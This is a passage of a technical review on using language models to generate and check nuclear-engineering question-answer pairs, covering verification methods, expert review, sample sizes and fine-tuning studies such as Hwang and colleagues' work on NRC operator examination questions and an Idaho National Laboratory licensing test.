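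A wrong answer is more likely to pass the check when the same model writes and checks the pairs. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 write the pairs and then answer its own questions from the passage, and discarded any pair whose two answers differed. A misreading that GPT-4 makes consistently would pass this check. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) had already proposed checking with a different, preferably stronger, model.

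A round-trip check may or may not catch the Class II failure, because the fault is in the question, which the check does not test. A model given the passage and the generated question might find the sentence about Class III and give the same answer, so the check would keep the pair, or it might find the sentence about immediate shutdown and give a different answer, so the check would discard it. Long answers are also harder to compare. A program can match "1903" with "1903", but deciding whether two paragraphs about backup power agree takes another judgement, usually by another model.

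A round-trip check would also catch few flaws in generated rationales, the step-by-step explanations that Hwang and colleagues produced for examination questions. Their prompt supplied the correct option and required the explanation to end by naming it, so the final letter would match even if the reasoning was bad. They dropped one of 3,578 items at this stage, because the call to the generator model failed, and they report no quality filter.

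### Comparing the answer with its source

Another approach is to check whether the source passage entails the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. This check suits the Class II pair better, because nothing in the article's sentence about the inverters supports the added claim of "continuous power supply". It would not flag the voltage answers, which match their passage and lack only a caveat from elsewhere in the article.

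*HalluGuard* (2025) reports how well models make this judgement on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people have marked whether documents support model-written claims. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B, a general model, averaged 77.6%, and MiniCheck-7B, a smaller specialised checker, averaged 77.4%. On ExpertQA, the part that uses questions from experts, they scored only 60.2% and 59.2%. Nuclear text is probably closer to ExpertQA than to the news summaries elsewhere in the collection, though nobody in the Ontario work tested this.

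These percentages greatly affect how many answers an expert has to read and how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated answers are not supported by their sources, and a checker is right 78% of the time on both supported and unsupported answers. It flags 39 of the unsupported answers along with 209 supported ones. An expert then reads 248 answers instead of 1,000, and 11 unsupported ones remain among the 752 unread, or about 1.5%. If the checker is right only 60% of the time, the expert reads 410 answers, and 20 unsupported ones remain among the other 590, or about 3.4%.

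*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models on real conversations and concluded that they could not yet detect hallucinations reliably without special training. The larger models generally did better, but Qwen-3-32B, which had the highest precision, is small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models may well do better at both tasks.

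An entailment check will also pass any answer that faithfully repeats a misprint or an extraction error.

### Grading models and the experts they imitate

A grading model judges an answer, usually by comparing it with a reference. In recent studies, these models often agreed with experts about as closely as experts agreed with each other.

*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had models and pairs of experts decide whether answers to 101 tasks met each item on a list of criteria. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

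κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree and e is the share expected by chance. If both graders pass half the items, they will agree on half by chance alone, so an actual agreement of 80% gives κ = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, scored 0.605 and 0.603 against the experts. The experts scored 0.589 against each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.535.

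In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. The choices of the grading model, GPT-5.5, matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, while two experts' choices matched 58% of the time. With only 50 human judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the model's figure is 54% to 80%. Because the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing between two reports, the model's agreement with them is weak evidence that its judgements are correct.

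Experts agree more when the task has firmer standards. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked law exam answers, and their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.75. *LEXam* also cites earlier findings that grading models may favour their own answers or those of models from the same family. If GPT-4 wrote the pairs, another OpenAI model may therefore score them too highly.

The agreement figures come from tasks in which the grader judges someone else's answer against a fixed standard. When a generated pair is being checked, the reference answer is itself in doubt. Yuchi and colleagues gave their grading model a tested model's answer and the reference answer, but not the textbook passage, and told it to accept answers with the same meaning. Such a grader would mark a correct answer wrong if the reference were wrong. They list comparing its grades with expert judgement as future work. Idaho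 National Laboratory (2026) used a subject-matter expert alongside an automatic grader, statistical tests and similarity scores, but to evaluate models' answers rather than the question-answer pairs.

### What expert review has found

Little expert review of machine-written nuclear questions has been published. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Academic Assessment Design in Nuclear Engineering Education* describes a Kennesaw State University project, led by Eduardo Farfan, that used language models to generate assessment questions for two upper-level courses, Nuclear Reactor Simulation and Nuclear Fuel Cycle. The team refined its prompts over several rounds for technical correctness, conceptual depth and clear phrasing. In preliminary results, the models consistently produced questions that met the course objectives once the prompts worked. The team also found "occasional factual or contextual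 inaccuracies" and concluded that experts must review the questions before students see them. The published abstract gives neither the number of questions nor an error rate.

Yuchi and colleagues screened their generated questions by hand but do not report how many they rejected. Their final test has 1,239 pairs, of which the generator produced 283 short-answer questions and an unstated share of the 750 yes/no questions. Even without a breakdown of the causes, a rejection rate would show how much unreviewed output from a similar pipeline needs repair.

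More error rates are available for medical questions. *Large language models for generating medical examinations*, a systematic review of work with earlier models, tabulates how often reviewers found a wrong answer or a defensible alternative answer. Klang and colleagues found this in 14 of about 210 questions (6.6%), Ayub and colleagues in 5 of about 40 (13%), and Cheung and colleagues in 29 of 50 (58%). The rates probably vary so widely because the reviewers counted different things and the questions differed, and none of them can be used as an estimate for nuclear questions.

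Experts can also contribute before generation, when their time may be more useful. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), specialists in US environmental law chose nine environmental impact statements, selected excerpts, decided on ten types of question and wrote samples of each. GPT-4 then produced questions with answers and "proofs", the supporting text for each answer. Good excerpts are less likely to omit a condition the generator needs, and a proof saves the reviewer from searching the document. Someone still has to read each proof, because an accurate quotation can fail to support the answer.

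### How much a sample can show

Having experts review a random sample is much cheaper than having them read every pair, and it can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of the pairs is wrong and an expert checks n of them, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the expert finds no errors in 300 pairs, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, which could still mean about 100 wrong answers in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

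If a random sample of n pairs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free pairs. None of the nuclear studies reports how long a review takes. At an assumed five minutes per pair, reviewing 300 pairs takes 25 hours, 3,000 takes 250, and all 10,000 takes more than 800. If the five Ontario samples had been drawn at random and all five had been right, the error rate could still have been as high as 45%.

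The average error rate can also be low even when one kind of question has many errors. If a sample of 300 contained 30 of each of the ten kinds of question in Anwar's prompt and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for any one kind would be 9.5%, which gives little assurance about the troubleshooting questions.

The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every error. If a reviewer catches four errors in five and finds none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises only slightly, from 1% to about 1.2%. But a larger sample does not reveal errors that reviewers nearly always miss. Someone who checks the Class II answer against a single sentence about Class III may well pass it, and would probably also pass the next hundred answers that omit a condition stated on another page.

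## Experiments that trained models on generated nuclear data

Anwar and colleagues generated question-answer pairs from the CANDU textbook and scored the questions, but they left fine-tuning a model on the pairs to future work, so the pairs' value as training data is still unknown. In a companion paper on a small model trained from scratch, they suggest a similar next step, which is to take an existing small model such as GPT-2, train it further on nuclear text, and then fine-tune it on instructions.

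The limited evidence on training comes from other groups. Idaho National Laboratory fine-tuned a model on unmodified text from NRC documents, so that work doesn't test the effect of generated data. Lee trained a small model on question-answer pairs that GPT-4o had written in full. Hwang and colleagues trained a much larger model on real examination questions and used a language model only to write the explanations. Their study is more informative than Lee's, mainly because they tested their model on questions that the regulator had written.

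### A small model trained on GPT-4o's pairs

Lee used documents about boiling water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor and the steam drives the turbine. GPT-4o generated 1,304 question-answer pairs from them: 506 from guidance on severe accidents, 698 from reports on a reactor simulator and 100 from the NRC's training descriptions of plant systems. Lee kept 20% of the pairs (about 260) for testing, with the same mix of sources as the training set, and fine-tuned Gemma-3-1b, a Google model with about a billion weights, on the other 80% using LoRA.

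Lee scored the answers with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many of an answer's word sequences also occur in the reference answer:

BLEU = b × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor b is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

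BLEU is a poor measure of whether a technical answer is right. Suppose the reference answer is "Class II power can fail for about 4 milliseconds". The answer "Class II power can fail for about 4 minutes" is wrong by a factor of 60,000, but it scores 0.86 because eight of its nine words match. "The longest tolerable interruption is 0.004 seconds" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not measure factual accuracy and treats it as a proxy for clarity and fluency.

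Fine-tuning raised the average BLEU score from 0.027 to 0.150. It also cut the average answer from 71.4 words to 22.9, which probably explains much of the rise. A 71-word answer containing all of a 20-word reference answer would score only about 0.27, while a 23-word answer containing it would score 0.86. Before fine-tuning, the model added conversational filler to its answers and once spelled out BWR as "Bushel-Wall Reactor". Fine-tuning taught it to answer more like GPT-4o, but Lee did not measure how many more facts it got right.

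Even a better score would have been unreliable, because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs. If it had misread an acronym in ten pairs, on average eight would have gone into training and two into the test. A model that learnt the wrong meaning would then match the reference answers to both test questions, and a model that knew the right meaning would lose marks. Exposing the mistake would require questions and answers from another source.

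Some test questions may also closely resemble training questions. A generator that writes several pairs from one 800-character chunk is likely to produce two questions about the same fact. Lee divided the pairs in proportion to their source documents but does not mention keeping all the pairs from one chunk in the same set.

Lee mainly wanted to know what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the model computes to predict the next token. Lee compared the average value of each neuron in the last such layer before and after fine-tuning, and picked the six that had changed most. Lee then silenced them by setting their values to zero while the model answered. Silencing all six lowered the BLEU score from 0.150 to 0.139, a statistically significant drop. Silencing them one at a time mostly made no significant difference.

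Lee concludes that the model's new expertise lies in a circuit of neurons that work together, and suggests that regulators could one day monitor such circuits. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because silencing the six neurons removed only about 9% of the gain from fine-tuning. Most of what the model learnt must therefore be elsewhere. Lee also does not report the effect of silencing six random neurons, which might have lowered the score too.

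When asked why the water level matters for the jet pumps, which circulate water through the core, the fine-tuned model answered that it lets them run "effectively and efficiently". With one of the six neurons silenced, the model gave preventing pump damage as a reason, and the average BLEU score rose slightly, to 0.152. Lee suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model to give shorter answers that omit important details. Silencing a different neuron removed the name "Swedish Defense Equipment (SDEk)" from an answer about Swedish accident guidelines, which Lee counts as the loss of a core technical term. The name looks odd in an answer about reactor accidents, and Lee does not report checking it.

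### CurieLM and the Korean models

The French engineering company Assystem fine-tuned a language model for nuclear engineering before either of these studies. *CurieLM* (2024), by Bouhoun, Allali and colleagues, describes the result, a version of the open Mistral model fine-tuned on data obtained by the company's nuclear engineers. They report a 13% improvement over base models.

A month later, the company published less encouraging results in *Enhanced LLM for smart Knowledge Management in nuclear industry*, by Godest, El Alaoui and colleagues. The paper puts the training set at about 25,000 instructions from internal and open datasets. It does not state whether people or a language model wrote them, so it is unclear whether CurieLM was trained on generated data. On a confidential set of questions and answers from the company's experts, CurieLM answered 17% correctly, the Mistral model without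 fine-tuning 16% and GPT-4 Turbo 35%. The gain was one percentage point, compared with 13% earlier. A different test or model version may explain the gap, but the later figures give little reason to think that the fine-tuning helped.

Godest and colleagues argue that CurieLM is nevertheless more efficient than GPT-4 because it gets more accuracy per parameter (model weight). They divide CurieLM's score of 17 by its 7 billion parameters to get 2.43, and GPT-4's score of 35 by an assumed 200 billion to get 0.18. By this measure, a model with one billion parameters that answered 3% of the questions correctly would score higher than both. Computing cost matters to a company that has to run models on its own machines, but a lower cost doesn't make a wrong answer about nuclear safety more acceptable.

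They also had experts rate answers to 56 questions on nuclear safety, this time with CurieLM retrieving documents. CurieLM got a higher overall mark than GPT-4, 3.61 against 3.16, because its answers were shorter and clearer. But the experts rated GPT-4 higher for accuracy, 0.86 against 0.77, and much higher for completeness, 0.93 against 0.27. Like Lee's BLEU scores, the overall mark rewarded brevity, which made the smaller model seem more accurate and complete than it was.

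Assystem later used CurieLM to extract requirements from project documents. In *Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects with Generative AI*, Bourdon, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) report that this cut extraction time by 88% in a case study on a plant that makes nuclear fuel, but that people still have to verify the results.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) got larger gains and, as far as its papers show, did not use model-written pairs. In *Development and Deployment of AtomicGPT, a nuclear domain specific LLM* (2026), Yeom and Yu trained two small models on plain nuclear text and then fine-tuned them on instructions. The material came from glossaries, regulatory dictionaries, research papers and an encyclopedia. They expanded it by translating between Korean and English, and experts reviewed it. On 100 multiple-choice questions, one model's score rose from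 28% to 37% and the other's from 23% to 40%.

Yeom and Yu also tried each stage of training separately. Training on plain text helped mainly with multiple-choice questions, while fine-tuning on instructions helped mainly with questions that required a written description. This suggests that a model learns how to answer from instructions more than it learns new facts, which would also fit Lee's results.

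In *KAERI-GPT*, Yeom and Yu (2026) repeated the method with a 32-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 of the institute's internal reports. On the same multiple-choice questions, which come from the Korean licence examination for nuclear engineers, the new model scored 56, its base model 46 and GPT-4 48. The test has 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The researchers have not yet run the comparison that would separate the effect of the internal reports from that of the public text.

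### Real examination questions with generated rationales

In a study published in July 2026, Hwang, Lee and Alam fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights that can read text and images. They wanted a model that a utility could run on a single workstation with no network connection. Lee also trained the small model on GPT-4o's pairs.

The researchers used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, the NRC's former test for future reactor operators. According to the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations* page, each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions: 22 on components, 14 on reactor theory and 14 on thermodynamics. The NRC took 40 questions directly from its question bank, modified five others from the bank, and wrote five new ones. It had separate exams for boiling water reactors and pressurised water reactors. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps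 the water in the reactor from boiling, and a second circuit makes the steam.

The researchers tested the model on every exam paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each type of reactor. These had 700 questions, but the public copies mark three as deleted, leaving 697. For training, the researchers used the NRC's two question banks. Most of the test questions were also in the banks, so they reduced every question to lower-case letters and digits and removed any bank question that matched a test question. This removed 711 of the 4,289 bank questions. They lost one more during generation, leaving 3,577 in the training set.

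All the questions and correct answers in this training set come from the NRC. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only the rationales. For each question, it received the text, the four options, the correct option, any figure, and three passages from the Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks. Giving the model the correct option removes the risk that it picks a wrong one.

Fine-tuning then taught Gemma to reproduce the rationales. For a question X and a rationale made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training procedure tries to minimise

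L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the rationale, given the question and the tokens so far. A token that the model considers 90% likely adds 0.11 to L, and one that it considers 1% likely adds 4.6, so training works hardest on the steps that surprise the model. The sum does not include the tokens of the question, so the model learns to explain questions and not to write them. The researchers used LoRA with r = 16 and left the part of the model that processes images unchanged.

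### The pass mark and the results

A human candidate needed at least 80% to pass, and the NRC did not allow rounding up. Hwang and colleagues applied the same rule to each paper separately. A model needed 40 correct answers on a 50-question paper. It also needed 40 on the three papers that had 49 usable questions after the deletions, because 39 correct answers is 79.6%. Fine-tuned versions of the model scored 39 out of 49 four times on the two papers from 2017, the only year in which no version passed either paper.

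The researchers compared eight versions. Three used the model as Google released it, three used the model fine-tuned on the rationales, and two used models whose training also included retrieved handbook text.

| Training | Handbook text supplied with the question | Correct | 95% interval | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.94% | 48.2–55.6 | 0 of 14 |
| None | Fixed-size chunks | 62.27% | 58.6–65.8 | 0 of 14 |
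| None | Chunks that follow headings | 64.56% | 60.9–68.0 | 0 of 14 |
| Rationales | None | 75.61% | 72.3–78.7 | 4 of 14 |
| Rationales | Fixed-size chunks | 79.77% | 76.6–82.6 | 8 of 14 |
| Rationales | Chunks that follow headings | 77.62% | 74.4–80.6 | 5 of 14 |
| Rationales with retrieved text | Fixed-size chunks | 77.47% | 74.2–80.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Rationales with retrieved text | Chunks that follow headings | 75.47% | 72.1–78.5 | 4 of 14 |

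The best version answered 556 of the 697 questions correctly, two short of the 80% pass mark. Its confidence interval runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so its underlying ability could be above or below that mark. The interval is probably slightly too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent and some appear on more than one exam paper.

Passing 8 of 14 papers sounds like more than it is. If a candidate has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of passing a 50-question paper is

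Σ C(50, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 40 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are answered correctly. The sum comes to 58%, and 8 of 14 is 57%. To pass 19 papers in 20, the candidate would have to answer about 87% of questions correctly. Hwang and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They do not claim that the model passes the examination, and they note that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

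Counting the exam papers a model passes can give a different result from averaging its scores across questions. The best version averaged 80.23% on pressurised water reactors but passed only three of the seven papers, while on boiling water reactors it averaged 79.31% and passed five of seven. A very poor result on the 2015 boiling water reactor paper accounts for the lower average. Hwang and colleagues recommend counting papers because the regulator's standard applies to a single paper. That is fair, but the count is noisy because there are only 14 papers and one question decided the result on several of them. The average over 697 questions is better for comparing versions of the model.

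### What the gain may consist of

Fine-tuning alone raised the score by 23.7 percentage points, and retrieval with fixed-size chunks alone raised it by 10.3. Together they raised it by 27.8, about six points less than the sum of their separate gains. Hwang and colleagues infer that training on the bank's questions had already taught the model part of what the handbooks contain.

The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the generated rationales. Their results show that fine-tuning helped more than retrieval, but they do not separate the effect of the rationales from that of the questions. The model was trained on more than 3,500 genuine NRC questions with verified answers, in the same style and on the same topics as the test. To measure what the rationales added, the researchers would have needed to train another version on the same questions with only the correct letter, or with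 explanations written by people, and they report no such version. Other research suggests that rationales help, but how much they contributed here is unknown.

The low starting score may also partly reflect a problem with the set-up. Of the 697 questions, 136 come with a figure, usually a diagram of a system or component. The untrained model answered 71% of these correctly but only 47% of the questions without figures. Hwang and colleagues point out that the two groups cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a model that scores 71% on questions with figures might be expected to score higher than 47% on plain text. If the set-up was lowering its score, part of the gain came from overcoming that problem and not from learning nuclear engineering. The researchers' program could extract an option from nearly every reply, so unreadable answers were not the cause.

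Fine-tuning raised the score on questions without figures to 78%, but on the 136 questions with figures it lowered the number of correct answers from 97 to 89 (65%). A drop of eight on so few questions could be chance, but an overall gain of more than 20 points can still hide a loss on diagrams, which operators and engineers use all the time. Retrieving handbook text did not make up for the drop, since the system left out the handbooks' figures.

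The examination has also long been public. According to the NRC's *General Information* page, anyone can download both question banks, with answers, and every paper since January 2001. Google may therefore have trained Gemma on the test questions before Hwang and colleagues began. Gemma scored 52% before fine-tuning, which suggests that it had not memorised the questions in a form it could readily use. But removing test questions from the fine-tuning set does not remove them from the original training data, and fine-tuning might make partly memorised answers easier to retrieve.

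### Chunking and training with retrieved text

Hwang and colleagues cut the handbooks into chunks in two ways. The fixed-size method makes chunks of 1,000 characters, each sharing 200 characters with the next. The other method uses font sizes and the table of contents to find the headings, and makes each section a chunk, with an average length of about 1,435 characters.

To find relevant chunks, the researchers used BM25, a search formula that matches words instead of comparing embeddings. For each distinct word in the question and its options, a chunk gets

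w × 2.5f / (f + K),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, w is a weight that is higher for rarer words, and K is 1.5 for a chunk of average length and more for a longer one. In a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes w and ten occurrences contribute only about 2.2w, so repetition counts for little. The weight counts for much more. In a collection of 1,000 chunks, a word found in only one chunk has a weight of 6.5, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The system gave the model the four chunks with the highest totals.

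Chunks that followed headings worked better than fixed-size chunks by 2.3 points with the untrained model, but worse by 2.2 points after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues suggest that an untrained model benefits from the complete explanation of a topic that a whole section provides. They suggest that a fine-tuned model has already learned the topic and lacks only a particular fact or formula, which is more likely to be retrieved when chunks overlap. They conclude that engineers should not choose a chunking method with an untrained model and then keep it after fine-tuning.

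The advice is sensible because testing both methods again takes little effort. The explanation is less certain, because each difference amounts to about 15 of 697 questions and the researchers did not check whether the retrieved chunks contained the facts the model needed. They also used only one search method and warn that the reversal might disappear with another.

The two remaining versions of the model tested whether including retrieved text in training helps. Each training example began with four chunks from the handbooks, followed by the question and the same rationale as before. This method, called retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), is meant to teach the model to use relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.3 points with fixed-size chunks and 2.2 points with the other chunks.

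Hwang and colleagues think the most likely cause is the mismatch between the passages Gemini used and those in the training examples. Gemini's three passages came from an embedding search, while the four chunks in each example came from BM25, so a rationale could rely on an equation that those chunks did not contain.

The researchers could easily check the hypothesis by measuring how often the two searches found the same passages, and they name this as their main follow-up. They also offer two other possible causes. The handbooks may be so relevant that there was little distracting text for the model to learn to ignore, or the small set of LoRA weights may have had too little capacity to learn both the subject and how to handle retrieved text.

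RAFT's lower scores may also be due to chance, because Hwang and colleagues trained each model only once. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and they acknowledge that repeating it could shift scores by two or three points. They consider it meaningful that RAFT did worse in all four comparisons, for both reactor types and both chunking methods, and calculate that four coin tosses would all come out this way only one time in 16. But all four comparisons measure RAFT against the same fine-tuned model. If that model's single training run happened to go well, RAFT would look worse every time. Training each version several times would show whether the difference is real.

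### The 2015 paper and the near-duplicates

Hwang and colleagues looked for gaps in their training data after a poor result on the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors. The untrained model scored 48% on this paper, only 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type. The best fine-tuned version scored 68%, which was 11.3 points below its own average. The researchers argue that hard questions alone should have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, as happened on the 2020 paper for pressurised water reactors. They conclude that the question bank did not adequately cover some of the material in the 2015 paper.

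They conclude that anyone who fine-tunes a model for safety-critical use should audit which topics the training data covers. A model gives no warning when it lacks training on a topic, and its average score does not reveal the gap. This matters more for generated pairs, because the generator determines which topics the questions cover.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. On a paper with 50 questions, 3.7 points is about two questions and 11.3 points is about six, so the case rests on roughly four questions from a paper that stood out among 14. The results also include a counterexample. The untrained model with chunks that followed headings scored 60% on the 2015 paper, 8.1 points below its average, and a gap in fine-tuning data cannot explain that. The handbooks may cover the same topics poorly, or the paper may have been a little harder for any model that did reasonably well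 elsewhere. Every question in the bank is labelled with the knowledge it tests, so a breakdown by topic might show which explanation is right.

The training questions may also resemble the test questions too closely. The researchers' matching process removes a question only if its letters and digits are identical to those of a test question, so a question with a single changed number stays in the training set. They therefore compared each of the 124 test questions that had no exact match in the banks with every training question. They represented each question by its three-character sequences ("pump" contains "pum" and "ump"), gave rarer sequences more weight, and calculated the cosine similarity. The closest training question scored above 0.90 for 62 of the 124, and between 0.75 and 0.90 for another 31. Some of these were nearly identical to a training question, and others differed in substance.

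Removing all 93 questions changed the best version's score only from 79.77% to 79.80%, which implies that the model had answered 74 of them (79.6%) correctly. If it had been repeating memorised answers, it should have done better on these questions than on the rest. The number of papers it passed rose from eight to nine, again showing that this count is sensitive to small changes.

The check covers only those 124 questions. For the other 573, the researchers had removed the identical question from the training set, but they do not report looking for close variants. There may be many, because the banks collect questions that the NRC has used since 1988, and each exam paper included five that the NRC had made by modifying older ones. Training on a question that asks for the same calculation with different numbers is a legitimate way to learn the method, and human candidates studied from the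 same banks. But the test therefore measures performance on familiar kinds of question, and its score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a problem that the NRC had never set.

### Unchecked reasoning and missing plant knowledge

Hwang and colleagues did not filter the rationales or check whether the fine-tuned model's own explanations were sound. A correct option earned the same mark even if the reasoning was faulty, so the model could have learned habitual errors from Gemini's explanations without any effect on its score. In the training data, 121 questions had fewer than four answer options in the proper place, and 108 of these had none, because a program had left the options inside the question text. Gemini wrote rationales for these questions too, and the researchers trained on them.

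This limits how far the study supports fully generated pairs like those from the Ontario textbook. The NRC's answers fixed the conclusion of every rationale, and its examination provided an independent test. A generator that works from a plant manual has no such answers or test. The study makes a reasonable case for generating explanations where trustworthy questions and answers already exist, but these are scarce in nuclear engineering.

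The examination also covers only the general part of an operator's knowledge. A candidate for a reactor operator's licence must also pass a 75-question written examination, walk through the plant with an examiner, and demonstrate the job in the plant's simulator (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2024). These stages involve the systems and procedures of a particular plant. Hwang and colleagues recommend their model only as an assistant to a licensed operator, with sources that the operator can check, because even their best version gets about one question in five wrong.

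There seems to be no published score for a leading closed model on the same NRC examination papers. Hwang and colleagues left such models out because many utilities could not send them plant data. The nearest comparison is from EPRI (2026), a research institute funded by power companies, which tested models on its own questions about the power sector. The leading models scored about 83% to 86% on multiple-choice questions, and open models that a company can run itself reached about 81%. Scores on open-ended questions were about 27 points lower. These figures make it plausible that a stronger model would pass the NRC's papers without fine-tuning, but they do not show it, because the questions are different. Gemini 3 Flash was an obvious model to test because it wrote the rationales, but Hwang and colleagues do not report how it scores on the examination without being given the answers.

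## Testing models with generated questions and with expert-written ones

The NRC examination does not test knowledge of any one plant's licensing documents. Mapes and colleagues had a language model write a test on such a document, a request to raise the output of the Joseph M. Farley plant by 1.7%. In the same project, nuclear experts reviewed models' answers and drafts by hand and found errors that the automatic test could not have caught.

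### How the Idaho test works

The test uses three models. The first reads the request, which is about 150 pages long, extracts three facts from every page and turns the 450 facts into questions. The published example gives one fact, that the uncertainty calculation for the leading edge flow meter (LEFM) follows Performance Test Code 19.1 of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The meter measures the plant's water flow so precisely that the plant can safely run a little closer to its power limit. The matching question is "On what standard is the LEFM uncertainty calculation based?"

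The tested model then answers the questions. In the example, it replied that the calculation typically follows Performance Test Code 19.1-1985, and added a sentence about the code's purpose. A grading model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, compares the answer with the original fact and rates how close they are from 0 to 100. The example answer got 95. The tested model's score is its average over the 450 questions.

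The grading model can check an answer only against the fact. The tested model's answer named the 1985 edition of the code, but the fact gives no edition, so the grading model could not check whether 1985 was right. Editions matter in licensing, and in one of the Idaho drafting trials an expert caught a model citing the wrong edition of another ASME code.

Mapes and colleagues tested each of three models in three ways: without retrieval, with keyword search, and with a search that used Atomic Canyon's embedding model for nuclear documents.

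| Tested model | No retrieval | Word-matching search | Atomic Canyon search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiVA (the laboratory's own service, running on GPT-4o) | 58.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3.5, fine-tuned on about 2 million ADAMS documents | 49.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| Repeating the question as the answer | 5.0 | – | – |

The last row is a baseline in which each answer simply repeats the question, as students sometimes do in the hope of partial credit. Its score of 5.0 shows that this grader gives very little credit for doing so. Mapes and colleagues also report AiVA's average as 10.52 times the baseline, but that ratio is not informative. If the grader had given the repeated questions 2.5 instead of 5, the ratio would have doubled even though AiVA's answers were the same.

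Retrieval helped the weakest model and hurt the strongest. Mapes and colleagues do not state which documents the search covered in this test. In an expert-reviewed trial on the same plant, they deliberately left the request itself out of the search. If they did so here too, the search could find only facts that also appeared in other documents, and otherwise gave the model irrelevant pages. The Atomic Canyon search did worse than plain word matching with all three models, although the researchers chose it expecting its nuclear vocabulary to help.

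The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 scored 16.5 points more than Llama 3.2 3B without retrieval, and the two models are similar in size. The original Phi-3.5 was not tested, so some or all of the difference may have existed before Idaho fine-tuned the model.

To avoid bias, Mapes and colleagues kept the grading model separate from the models that wrote and answered the questions, but they were less careful about separating the question writer from the tested models. The question writer they name is a version of AiVA for long documents, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the top scorer was AiVA running on GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models may well pick out similar facts and phrase them in similar ways. The grader was also related to one of the tested models, Llama 3.2 3B, but that model came last, so any bias in its favour was too small to change the order.

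### What a score below 60 can show

Mapes and colleagues conclude from the scores that the models had not memorised ADAMS. They presume the developers trained the models on it, but argue that a model that had memorised it would have scored closer to 90. They therefore consider contamination insignificant in this test, and cite the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, which found that contamination had little effect.

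An average cannot support that conclusion. A model that answered 254 of the questions perfectly from memory, and did no better than the baseline on the other 196, would average 58.6. A model that remembered every page vaguely could get the same score. Scores for individual questions would help distinguish these cases, but Mapes and colleagues publish only averages. If the questions were sound, a low average does make it unlikely that a model remembered nearly the whole request.

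According to Mapes and colleagues, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 was trained on the whole of ADAMS, including every license amendment request, in three passes. The test was therefore contaminated, because the model had already seen the source of the questions, yet it scored only 49.4. This suggests that fine-tuning a small model on a plant's documents may not teach it their contents, but it does not show what the model would score on a document it had never seen.

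The wording of the questions may also have kept scores down. The question about the LEFM does not name the plant. A model can still answer it because many plants follow the same code, but a correct answer then shows knowledge of common practice and not necessarily of the Farley request. Other facts, like the containment design pressure, differ from plant to plant, so a question about them is unanswerable if it doesn't identify the plant. The published instruction is to turn the facts into questions, with no requirement to name the plant. If one question in five were unanswerable for this reason and earned 5 points, a model that knew the whole request could average at most 81.

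Mapes and colleagues also do not report that an expert checked the 450 facts. Experts took part in the project's other four trials, but not in this one. There was reason to check the facts, because the long-document version of AiVA had made mistakes with the same request. When the researchers asked it to copy the section on control rod drive mechanisms, it reproduced the text almost perfectly but twice wrote "CROM" instead of "CRDM", because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had misread a letter. In the test, a misreading like this would become part of the reference answer.

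The fixed quota of three facts per page is another weakness. Some pages of a licensing document have dozens of important values and others have almost none, yet each contributes three questions. A model could therefore earn as many marks for a minor detail as for a safety limit.

### Four ways to fail on one sentence

For the expert-reviewed trials, Mapes and colleagues took a single sentence from the Farley request, which states that the containment spray system keeps peak containment pressure below the design pressure of 54 pounds per square inch during two kinds of accident. They asked Microsoft's small Phi-3 model about the facts in this sentence, with a search over about 7,000 pages of the plant's safety analysis report, its technical specifications and the generic bases. An expert then compared the answers with the sentence. The researchers chose facts and wordings they expected to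 cause trouble, so the results show kinds of failure but cannot be used to estimate how often they happen.

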